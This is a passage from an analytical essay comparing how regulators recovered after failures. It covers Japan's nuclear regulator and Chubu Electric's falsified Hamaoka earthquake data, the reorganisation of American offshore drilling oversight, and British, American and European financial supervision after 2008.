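The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises reviews in which senior regulators from several countries examine another country's regulator. The first team to examine the NRA came in January 2016 and found a serious weakness in its inspections. According to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016), the team's French leader, Philippe Jamet, said that inspectors could not move freely around a plant or respond quickly to a problem. Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* reported that Japan's 150 inspectors took a two-week training course, whereas American inspectors trained for two years.

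The government strengthened the inspectors' powers. An 18-member team returned in January 2020 and found that Japan had carried out many of the recommendations, Nuclear Engineering International reported. This is reasonable evidence that scheduled outside review can correct a weakness before it leads to an accident.

A third IAEA mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the agency sent its report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Peer review can also provide arguments for lighter regulation. In 2026, JAIF described 12 proposals that included matching regulation more closely to risk, an idea it credited to an IAEA mission, and leaving more time between some inspections.

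In these reviews, visiting teams examine a regulator's laws, staffing and procedures, but do not recalculate the figures that power companies submit. The company that runs the Hamaoka plant was already manipulating its earthquake data when the teams visited in 2016 and 2020.

### Too close to the industry, or too distant

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the authority. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group, thinks the industry is regaining its influence. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) reports that the number of staff on loan from private companies has grown significantly since 2012. Some come from regulated companies or their subcontractors and work in licensing departments and regional offices. They are not allowed to handle business connected with their employers, and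 CNIC accepts that they are a fairly small part of a workforce of 1,064.

The three-year recruitment bar evidently does not prevent these loans. The no-return rule does not prevent them either, because it covers moves to government offices, and people on loan from a company normally return to that company. CNIC does not identify any decision that such a person influenced, so it has shown a risk of the shared outlook Kwak described, not an instance of capture. The authority also gains technical knowledge from the loans.

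CNIC's second complaint concerns deadlines. Companies had five years to build the backup facilities against terrorism, and in 2020 Kyushu Electric had to stop a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline. CNIC's *15 Years since the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2026) criticises the authority for deciding to revise the rules after several companies missed their deadlines. The statement does not show whether the authority gave way to an industry that the government wanted to help or recognised that the timetable was impractical.

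Kazuto Suzuki, writing for an independent review ten years after the accident, argues that the authority is too distant from the companies. He borrows the term "homework" regulation from Tsuyoshi Shiina, who worked for the parliamentary commission, to describe a system in which the regulator sets detailed tasks, the company completes them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. Suzuki would prefer the regulator to set a goal, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and require each company to work out how to achieve it.

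Suzuki thinks homework regulation encourages companies to stop improving once they have passed, and executives he quotes agree. It also leaves the regulator to foresee every hazard, and he fears that the public will come to believe it has done so, which would be a new version of the myth that nuclear power was completely safe. George Apostolakis, a former American nuclear regulator, told the review that the Japanese commissioners had "isolated themselves" to prove their independence. Public meetings add to the problem, because a distrusted company will find it hard to ask for a rule change in front of an audience. The authority has also not always been open. Japanese newspapers reported that commissioners and officials had settled a policy on volcanic ash in private before the public session.

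More dialogue might produce better rules, but it would also give the companies a way to regain the influence that the parliamentary commission condemned. It would depend heavily on the companies' honesty, which the Hamaoka scandal put in doubt.

### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquake data

Hamaoka is the only nuclear plant owned by Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest power company. It stands on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, where scientists expect a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, an undersea boundary between tectonic plates. The company shut the plant's reactors in 2011 at the government's request and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of them.

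Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking that the plant might face, known as the design basis ground motion. Nobody can predict the exact shaking from a future earthquake, so engineers simulate it. The company told the authority that it generated 20 seismic waves at random for each scenario and chose the one whose response spectrum was closest to the average as the "representative wave". A response spectrum shows how strongly different structures would shake.

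The company in fact used two other methods, which CNIC (2026) sets out.

- In Method 1, staff generated one set of 20 waves after another until a set produced a representative wave close to what they wanted. This began by about 2012, and the company used it in at least 105 of the 225 assessments under investigation.
- In Method 2, staff chose the wave they wanted first. They then created or selected 19 others so that their choice would come out closest to the average.

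CNIC's *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* reports Chubu Electric's explanation that a stricter demand from the regulator prompted Method 2. In May 2018 the regulator told the company to treat a fault beside the plant as active. It also told the company to assume that the layer in which earthquakes occur began 5 kilometres underground instead of 8, a more severe condition.

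A contractor picked favourable data for the company from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases from nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose one number describes the strength of each wave, and these numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The average of 20 random waves varies much less, with a standard deviation of

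*σ*/√20 ≈ 0.22*σ*.

The average of a single set will therefore usually be close to the true average. But if someone divides 1,000 waves into 50 sets and keeps the weakest set, its average should be about half a standard deviation below the true average. The chosen set would still consist of random waves, so a reviewer who saw only that set would have little reason to object. Method 2 allows a larger distortion, because the other 19 waves can make even a very weak wave look average.

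### How the falsification came to light

Whistleblowers inside Chubu Electric raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, which senior managers dismissed, according to World Nuclear News. The authority did not detect the problem, and in September 2023 it broadly accepted the company's estimate of a maximum acceleration of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times that of gravity.

The authority learned of the manipulation from a whistleblower in February 2025. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026) reports the authority's account that the information came through a reporting system set up under the nuclear reactor regulation law. Some news reports mention only an outside tip. The authority has protected the person's identity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same person had complained inside the company.

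The authority began questioning Chubu Electric in May 2025. It made an exception to its policy of openness and kept the matter quiet to protect the whistleblower and the investigation. After the questioning began, the company retroactively collected and rewrote data in 69 of the 225 assessments. The company admitted misconduct in December, and the authority suspended its review of the plant that month.

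The public found out in January 2026. Shinsuke Yamanaka, the authority's chairman, called the company's conduct "a fabrication of screening data" (Jiji Press, *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*, 2026). The authority then decided to inspect the company's headquarters and demand documents (van Evert, *Japanese nuclear power company falsified earthquake data*, 2026).

Chubu Electric appointed a committee of outside lawyers, whose report became public on 14 September. The lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). They could not judge the other 17 because the records were incomplete, according to Zhang's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

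The committee did not link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairperson, Satoru Katsuno, directly to the manipulation. But top managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the slow progress of the review. Hayashi and Katsuno resigned, and the company withdrew its applications, though it intends to apply again. In November the company announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

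On 1 December, Japanese media reported that the authority's secretariat had placed the case in the most serious of its four categories. They expected a penalty before the end of the year. The authority had by then stopped the restart but not yet punished the company.

### Reliance on the company's data

The NRA had legal independence, specialist staff, public meetings and strong powers, but the falsification continued for more than a decade. Its reviewers judged whether the company's stated method and results were acceptable but did not confirm that the company had used that method. Public meetings couldn't make up for this, because outsiders saw the same false account that the company gave the regulator.

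Capture explains the failure poorly, because the authority had demanded harsher assumptions. Those demands gave Chubu Electric a stronger motive to cheat, but the authority's ability to catch cheating did not increase to match. Suzuki's criticism of homework regulation fits the case well, because the company's staff concentrated on producing an answer that would pass.

The authority now has to decide how far to trust companies' calculations. In parliament on 24 November, the Communist politician Kotaro Tatsumi urged it to run independent analyses, known as cross-checks. Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported the exchange in *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026). Tatsumi said that, according to the lawyers' report, Chubu Electric's staff had feared cross-checks most, and some of the misconduct would never have happened if the authority had run them. Yamanaka replied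 that the authority was considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable, but would not run cross-checks.

Traceable records would make it harder to discard inconvenient results, but the company would still create and hold them, and Chubu Electric was willing to rewrite data while under investigation. Cross-checks would need more specialists and computing time, though the authority could limit this work by checking a sample. At least 208 of the 225 assessments were improper, so one chosen at random would have had at least a 92 per cent chance of being improper. Recognising the manipulation from that one assessment would have been harder, because a single weak result could be due to chance. If a dozen independent calculations had consistently given stronger shaking than the company's, the difference would have been much harder to attribute to chance.

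The dependence goes further in American aviation than it did in Japan, because manufacturers' staff carry out some checks on the regulator's behalf. The Hamaoka case also suggests a gap in the list of eight design features. None of them covers the safeguard that worked there, which was a protected way for insiders to report misconduct directly to the regulator.

### American offshore drilling

From 1982 to 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers. A federal investigation concluded in 2011 that combining leasing with safety regulation had caused "a confusion of goals" and left the agency more open to outside pressure, although Carrigan's research complicates the claim that the oil industry had captured it.

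The interior secretary ordered the agency broken up in May 2010, within weeks of the explosion. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue collection. By late 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety.

The separation of leasing from safety ended on 10 July 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration with immediate effect. Revenue collection remains separate. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, puts one director in charge of both leasing and safety and allows nine months to settle the internal structure.

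The department argues in the order that companies' operational failures were the main cause of the 2010 disaster, that the safety rules adopted since then remain in force, and that having two bureaus duplicated managers and support staff. The first argument does not refute the 2011 finding, because a company can cause an accident that a less conflicted regulator might have prevented. The department also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, so the safety regulator is again explicitly tied to promoting drilling.

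Before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate the plan. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Jared Huffman's office, states that the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent, although Burgum said he wanted more inspectors. The lead investigator of the 2011 commission called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator who has since left government, thought a well-designed single agency could still focus on safety.

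### Reform by statute and reform by order

A minister can reorganise a regulator quickly by order. The American reorganisation began within weeks of the disaster, whereas Japan took about 18 months to open its new regulator. But a later minister can undo an order just as quickly. Burgum did not need a vote in Congress to merge the bureaus, while a Japanese minister who wanted to put the NRA back inside METI would have to persuade the Diet to change the law.

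A statute protects a regulator's existence better than it protects everything the regulator does. In 2023 the Diet moved the limits on reactors' operating lives from the nuclear regulation law to one that METI administers, and it allowed companies to exclude some shutdown time when counting a reactor's years of operation. The NRA itself decided to revise the deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities. Bodies created by order can also last. The separate American revenue office came from the same set of orders as the safety bureau and has survived. A comparison of two countries with different political systems cannot establish a general rule, but it supports putting the most important separation into law.

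### How far each regulator recovered

The NRA improved in some ways, setting much stricter standards and gaining a better inspection system after the 2016 peer review. Japan has not had another accident on the scale of Fukushima, but only 11 reactors were operating in September 2026, so this is weak evidence that oversight works. Hamaoka was a serious failure of review, although the whistleblower came forward before the plant could restart. For American offshore drilling, the Interior Department reports more than 12,000 inspections a year, but that count doesn't show whether the inspections prevent accidents.

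The NRA has improved most clearly in its independence. It has refused and delayed restarts at great cost to the industry, even though it still depends on companies for data and borrows some of their staff. The American safety bureau was independent of the leasing bureau for about 15 years, but both answered to the same interior secretary, and they have since merged.

Neither case provides good evidence about trust. The Japanese polls concern nuclear power, and the dispute over the American merger shows the views of politicians and former officials, not those of the wider public.

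The NRA has been fairly durable, lasting 14 years and keeping its legal independence through several changes of prime minister. Its response to Hamaoka will test whether it can also correct one of its own weaknesses. The American reform has been much less durable, and staff cuts could weaken safety oversight further even if the rules stay the same.

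## Financial regulators after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis discredited bank regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Britain split its regulator in two, Congress abolished one agency and created another, and the EU added new authorities above the national ones. All three also made banks hold more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and more liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly when depositors want their money back). Most of these changes were still in place in 2026, but governments on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to loosen the rules to help their banks compete.

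### Northern Rock

The Financial Services Authority (FSA, not to be confused with the food agency) regulated nearly all of British finance. It worked to keep firms solvent (prudential regulation) and checked how they treated customers (conduct regulation).

Its first public failure was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied on short-term borrowing in financial markets. Those markets froze in the summer of 2007, and in September depositors queued to take out their savings. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel had decided eighteen months before the run that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision. The panel had lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three.

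Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the FSA in January 2008 for giving Northern Rock too little time and too few resources, as Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock* reported. Two months later the FSA published a summary of its internal audit. The auditors found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness in its business model, and that the supervisors' own managers had not checked their work properly, according to 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008). Key meetings had not been recorded. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, acknowledged that supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard. But he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

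The audit treated the failure as poor execution of a sound policy. After reading it, the FSA's board confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation", in which the regulator sets broad aims and firms decide how to meet them, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*.

Like the FSA, the Treasury and the Bank of England were unprepared. In 2004 the three had together identified gaps in their plans for dealing with a failing bank, but the NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* records that they did not make closing those gaps a priority.

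### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to save it. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) reached a more uncomfortable conclusion than the earlier audit. It found that, with one exception, the FSA staff supervising RBS had done what their managers expected, but that the approach those managers had designed was wrong.

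Only six people supervised RBS in August 2007. The FSA also gave a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision to firms that cooperated and seemed well run, and RBS received it in both 2006 and 2007. The same team monitored the bank's solvency and its treatment of customers, so a scandal over how it treated customers could draw attention away from its solvency. Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, only one of which related to whether banks were sound. The FSA did not rate any of the largest British banks as "high" risk until May 2008.

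International capital rules were also far too weak. Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The FSA estimated that, by the stricter definition adopted after the crisis, RBS had a common equity ratio of about 2 per cent at the end of 2007. A loss of £2 on every £100 of risk-weighted assets would have wiped out that equity. The new standard for a bank like RBS was at least 9.5 per cent, which would have prevented it from bidding for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007. RBS did not need the FSA's approval for that disastrous purchase, and went ahead after receiving "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information.

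Before the crisis, British ministers wanted light supervision. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Tony Blair complained that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was heavy-handed, its chairman reassured him that only six staff supervised HSBC, one of the country's largest banks. The law also required the FSA to consider the competitiveness of British finance.

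The FSA had an interest in sharing the blame, but these statements were on the record. They make it hard to establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. Pressure from ministers and a common belief among regulators worldwide that financial innovation had made banking safer can explain the light supervision without a deliberate scheme by the banks.

Outside review had not helped either. The National Audit Office examined the FSA in April 2007, five months before the run on Northern Rock, and a Treasury minister cited its report as proof that the regulator was "a world leader in a number of areas". Another review in 2008 rated the FSA highly against government principles for reducing the burden of inspection. Regular review is a poor safeguard if the reviewers share the agency's assumptions, or if the government asks them to check the wrong thing.

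The FSA was also judging itself in the RBS report, as Euromoney complained in its headline, *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself*. The FSA first closed its investigation with a short statement in December 2010 and produced the full account only after an outcry in Parliament. The Treasury Committee then took evidence from two specialist advisers of its own, which UK Parliament's *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published* (2011) made available. Euromoney's complaint is only partly fair, because although the FSA took no action against the bankers, it did call its own senior managers' decisions "seriously mistaken", if only in retrospect.

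### Two regulators instead of one

The coalition government had announced the FSA's abolition in June 2010, well before the RBS report appeared. Two bodies replaced it in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and oversees markets. Adair Turner, the FSA's last chairman, argued that a body with only prudential duties would keep watching the banks in calm years, when everyone else had stopped worrying about them.

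By then the FSA had already changed how it worked. It began overhauling supervision in April 2008, before RBS failed, and by 2011 it had 23 people supervising that bank. FSA fines more than trebled in three years. So Britain's most visible improvements in supervision came from reforming the old body before replacing it. The replacement was also less complete than it looked, because the FCA is legally the same company as the FSA under a new name.

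### Personal responsibility for bankers

Turner devoted much of his foreword to why nobody at the top of RBS had been punished. The law did not make executives strictly liable for a bank's failure. The FSA's lawyers needed proof that a particular person had been dishonest, lacked integrity or was incompetent, and a bad commercial judgement did not count unless it was clearly unreasonable at the time. There were no standards for judging RBS's research on ABN AMRO before its bid, and other hostile bidders typically did about as little research.

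He set out several remedies. Parliament could introduce strict liability, though this might be unjust in some cases and deter good people from working in banks. It could automatically ban the leaders of a failed bank from senior jobs in finance unless they could show that they had tried to fix the causes. Or regulators could hold back more of bankers' pay for longer, and cancel it if the bank failed.

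The Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016, is milder than the first two. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can punish managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement before the regime began.

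Regulators have brought few cases. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the prudential regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system. There may be few cases because managers now take more care, or because cases are still too hard to prove. In 2025 the regulators roughly halved the minimum time banks must hold back senior managers' bonuses, to four years, although Turner had suggested lengthening it.

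### London Capital & Finance and the growth objective

The FCA failed an early test in what was supposed to be its speciality. London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019 after selling about £237 million of risky "mini-bonds" to some 11,600 people, many of them new to investing. The FCA did not regulate most sales of these bonds, but it had authorised the company for other activities, and the company advertised that authorisation to look safe.

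Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge who investigated for the Treasury, reported in December 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. She found that FCA staff had mishandled warnings from outsiders and paid too little attention to business outside their formal remit, even when an authorised firm was doing it. Separating conduct from prudential work had created a dedicated conduct regulator, but that separation did not ensure that the regulator would look at a whole company and act on what it found.

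In 2023 Parliament gave both regulators a secondary objective to help the British economy, particularly the financial sector, grow and compete internationally. The FSA had only been required to "have regard" to competitiveness. The newer duty is stronger in one way, because the regulators must pursue it as far as they reasonably can, but it ranks below safety and consumer protection.

It is too early to blame any failure on the objective, but the regulators have since moved several times in the direction firms wanted. In 2024 the FCA proposed naming more of the companies it was investigating. The backlash, described in Retail Banker International's *Comparing regulatory approaches to financial services enforcement*, forced a second consultation, and the FCA dropped the main part of the plan in March 2025. That December the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' overall capital from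 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets, partly because it judged their assets to be less risky. The lower figure is still many times what RBS had, although the measures are not identical.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

American banks can choose their regulator to some extent, because the supervisor depends on the type of banking licence. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw thrifts, which are lenders that specialise in mortgages. It was funded by the fees they paid, so it lost income when a large thrift changed its licence and gained income when a bank switched from another agency. Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, came under the office's supervision in 2007.

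Washington Mutual supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue. Senate investigators later found that the office's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years, while their superiors took hardly any formal action. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with about $307 billion in assets, still the largest bank failure in American history. The examiners had the expertise to find the problems, but the office had a financial reason not to force the bank, its largest source of revenue, to fix them.

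Congress abolished the office in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among three existing agencies. This removed the worst of the competition, but banks can still choose between national and state licences, and the agency that took over most of the thrifts is also funded by fees. The industry also funds FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, but most brokers have no rival regulator to switch to.

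Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision in 1989 to replace a thrift regulator disgraced by the collapse of hundreds of savings institutions. The new office had a different name but still depended on the industry it regulated.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The same act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices mortgages, credit cards and other products. Congress tried to protect it in two ways. The bureau would have a single director, who would serve for five years and whom the president could dismiss only for a stated cause. It would also draw its money, up to a fixed limit, from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so it would not need Congress to approve its budget each year.

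By January 2025 the bureau's enforcement and supervision had produced about $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers. This total is a better measure of the bureau's activity than of the harm it prevented.

The Supreme Court struck down the protection for the director in 2020. It upheld the funding arrangement in 2024, but the arrangement protected the bureau less than its designers must have hoped. In February 2025 the Trump administration's acting director told staff to stop work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. The administration later tried to dismiss most of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight. Congress then cut the funding limit by nearly half.

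In November 2025 the administration argued that the Federal Reserve, which had been running at a loss, had no earnings to fund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A federal judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 the bureau's acting director requested $145 million. The bureau's designers had protected its funding from a hostile Congress, but not from a director who didn't want to request it. The bureau had survived as a legal body, but with much less capacity to act.

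### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court extended the principle to commissions, which have several leaders instead of one. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump had removed from the Federal Trade Commission. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss her, and it overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar agencies probably now serve at the president's pleasure.

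Governors of the Federal Reserve are an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld their protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case. The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

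Congress could still require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it acts, or require a vote large enough to need support from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that either rule could slow an agency or stop it from acting at all. Congress could also take powers back from an agency that had lost its independence, but Justice Gorsuch expected a president to veto this.

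The Japanese and American energy cases suggested that a statute protects a regulator better than a minister's order does. *Slaughter* adds a condition, because a statute gives no protection if the courts find it unconstitutional.

In *Why (Dis)Trust in Regulation Is Now a Core Business Risk*, the law professor Cristie Ford treats this as part of a wider change. She argues that markets depend on justified trust, which regulators earn by being honest, competent and reliable. If regulators' decisions depend on political allegiance, companies can no longer be confident that obeying the rules will protect them. She warns businesses against seeking favours instead. Her argument is mainly about principle, and she does not measure how far trust has fallen.

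### The loosening of 2018 and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the stricter post-crisis standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, with some exceptions (DLA Piper, 2023). The Federal Reserve rewrote its own rules the following year. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, was growing very quickly at the time but stayed below the new threshold, so it faced lower capital and liquidity requirements.

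Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. When it revealed a loss in March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks later. Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was, had been slow to make it fix the problems they did find, and had worked under weaker rules and a less assertive policy. Supervisors had issued 54 findings against the bank since 2019, according to the Federal Reserve, and 31 were still open when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The hours scheduled for supervising the bank had fallen by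 more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

Accounts differ on whether the loosening caused the failure. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to meet a higher standard of proof. Smith, Masters and colleagues reported a reply from Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's job when the policy changed. He said the review gave no evidence that this had affected the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. The American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Barr was judging a predecessor from the other party, so some caution is reasonable, but his review is more careful than its critics suggest. The Federal Reserve conceded in *Key Takeaways* that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, and claimed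 only that they would probably have made it more resilient.

The 31 open findings are harder to explain away. They resemble the 500 deficiencies at Washington Mutual, although the Federal Reserve did not depend on Silicon Valley Bank for its income. Removing a bad financial incentive does not guarantee that supervisors will use their powers. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) separately found that supervisors had not changed their approach to the bank as its risks grew.

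By contrast, a witness whose testimony the House Oversight Committee (2023) published argued that examiners had become distracted by matters closer to "management consulting" and that tougher rules would not help unless examiners concentrated on core financial risks. The Federal Reserve has since adopted a similar view. In late 2025 it told examiners to focus on material financial risks, and it planned to cut the staff of its central supervision division by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Better focus could compensate for some of the lost staff, but the FSA's six-person team at RBS suggests that this has limits.

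### The European authorities

European governments spent €1.5 trillion in state aid to prop up their financial systems between 2008 and 2012, more than 12 per cent of the EU's annual output, according to EUbusiness. In January 2011 the EU opened three authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets. Everson's *A Technology of Expertise* describes them as semi-autonomous bodies that greatly extended European expert supervision. They write detailed rules and try to make national supervisors apply them consistently. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks.

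National regulators kept much of the everyday work, and some continued to favour domestic companies. BaFin, the German regulator, banned investors from betting against shares in the payments company Wirecard in 2019 and investigated the Financial Times, which had reported suspected fraud at the company. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. GlobalCapital's *National regulators must find new role as EU centralises* treats the episode as an egregious case of a regulator protecting a national champion. Europe's securities authority had not prevented the failure, though it criticised BaFin afterwards.

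Banks themselves have held up better. Their liquidity coverage ratio was 163 per cent at the end of 2025, according to PwC Legal's *The European Commission's report on banking competitiveness*, so they held far more liquid assets than they needed to survive a month of severe withdrawals. In *Diversity of the EU banking sector*, Pinto (2026), a board member of Portugal's central bank, credits the post-crisis rules with protecting European banks during the pandemic and the turmoil of 2023. That is plausible, but the pandemic was not a clean test of the banks because governments also supported borrowers on a huge scale.

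### Rangoni's study of trust repair

The political scientist Bernardo Rangoni has made the most direct attempt to explain how trust in a regulatory system returns after a disaster. He adapted ideas about trust repair from management research and tested them on European financial regulation after 2008. According to the University of York, he chose this case because trust seemed unlikely to recover. If it could recover after the financial and eurozone crises, the same methods of repairing trust might work after milder failures.

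Rangoni used process tracing, which examines how events unfold within a single case. The researcher works out in advance what evidence should exist if each step of a theory is right, then looks for it. Rangoni found a gradual recovery and concluded that three things together can be enough to produce one: public investigations that diagnose the failure, reforms that make a repeat less likely, and greater openness that shows the regulator has changed.

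The conclusion depends on how one measures recovery. Rangoni's wider project combined computer analysis of EU rules with case studies and survey data from another project, TiGRE, according to CORDIS's *How nature of regulation and levels of trust affect each other*. TiGRE found that trust in the main bodies within regulatory systems was higher than expected. But it began in 2020, so its surveys have no baseline from before the crisis and cannot by themselves show that trust fell and then recovered.

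Trust between supervisors is also distinct from public trust. *Trust matters in the single market, but how?* (2024) concerns trust between national supervisors, who need to rely on one another when a fund approved in one country can be sold in another. That trust could grow without the public noticing. The best-known figures on public trust are for the EU as a whole, which only about 40 per cent of citizens trusted according to *Helping the EU Win the Trust Game* (2019).

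Economic growth might also have restored some trust, whatever regulators did. *Crisis of Confidence* argues that Europeans who were more optimistic about economic recovery were more likely to trust the European Central Bank. One successful case cannot rule out this explanation or show that the three mechanisms would be enough elsewhere. Testing whether they are enough would require looking for regulators that did all three and still failed to regain trust. The FSA is a partial example. By 2008 it had published its failings over Northern Rock and begun serious reforms, and the government still abolished it, though its fullest disclosure came after that decision.

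### Replacement, reform and political support

Replacing a regulator helped most when its structure was the problem. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from Washington Mutual, and a better director could not have changed that. The FSA's worst faults, by contrast, were its priorities and staffing, which its own managers had begun to correct five years before the split. Separating prudential work from conduct probably makes those corrections easier to maintain, but the London Capital & Finance case shows that a new regulator can quickly develop blind spots too.

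The safety gains in banks' balance sheets have lasted longer than the protections for the regulators themselves. The common equity ratio of the largest American banks rose from 5.5 per cent in early 2009 to 12.5 per cent at the end of 2016. American regulators eased a limit on the largest banks' borrowing in November 2025, but they expected this to reduce the capital that parent companies must hold by less than 2 per cent. The consumer bureau, by contrast, lost most of its power in practice within a year of a change of president.

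Europe is now moving the same way. Angeloni (2026) suggests in *EU's Banks Need a Borderless Rulebook* that the European Commission's new focus on competitiveness may be the sharpest turn in its banking policy since 2014. The Commission plans to remove an extra requirement that supervisors can impose on banks with too much debt. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, has proposed making competitiveness a secondary objective, as Britain did. Looser rules in the United States add to the pressure, according to Bruegel's *Banking reform in the EU*. Each government can cite the others as a reason to relax its own rules, and ministers made similar arguments about London before 2008.

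### Verdicts

Trust is the hardest measure to judge, because most long-running surveys measure trust in banks, not in their regulators. Gallup found that the share of Americans with strong confidence in banks fell from 49 per cent in 2006 to 21 per cent in 2012. It had risen to 38 per cent by 2020 but fallen to 27 per cent by 2022, before Silicon Valley Bank failed. *The Persistence of Banking Crises on Trust* (Lakomaa and Sanandaji, 2024) finds that even long-past crises still depress trust in banks, so regulators should not expect a quick return to the old level.

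| Measure | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Much better on bank safety; serious failure over London Capital & Finance | Stronger large banks; supervisors saw trouble at Silicon Valley Bank and acted too slowly | Stronger banks, though not yet tested without heavy state support; BaFin failed over Wirecard |
| Independence | Better than under the FSA, but the growth objective gives ministers and firms a new argument | Better once thrifts lost their fee-dependent regulator; much worse since 2025 outside the Federal Reserve | Better at the European level; uneven among national regulators |
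| Trust | Unknown; no comparable surveys of the old and new regulators | Confidence in banks well below its level before the crisis; trust in regulators unknown | Gradual recovery according to Rangoni, with the cause uncertain |
| Durability | Good for the two bodies, which have lasted since 2013; some rules now looser | Good for capital so far; poor for the consumer bureau and for protected leadership | Good for the authorities; the rules face their first major loosening |

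## The American stockbrokers' self-regulator after the price-fixing scandal of the 1990s

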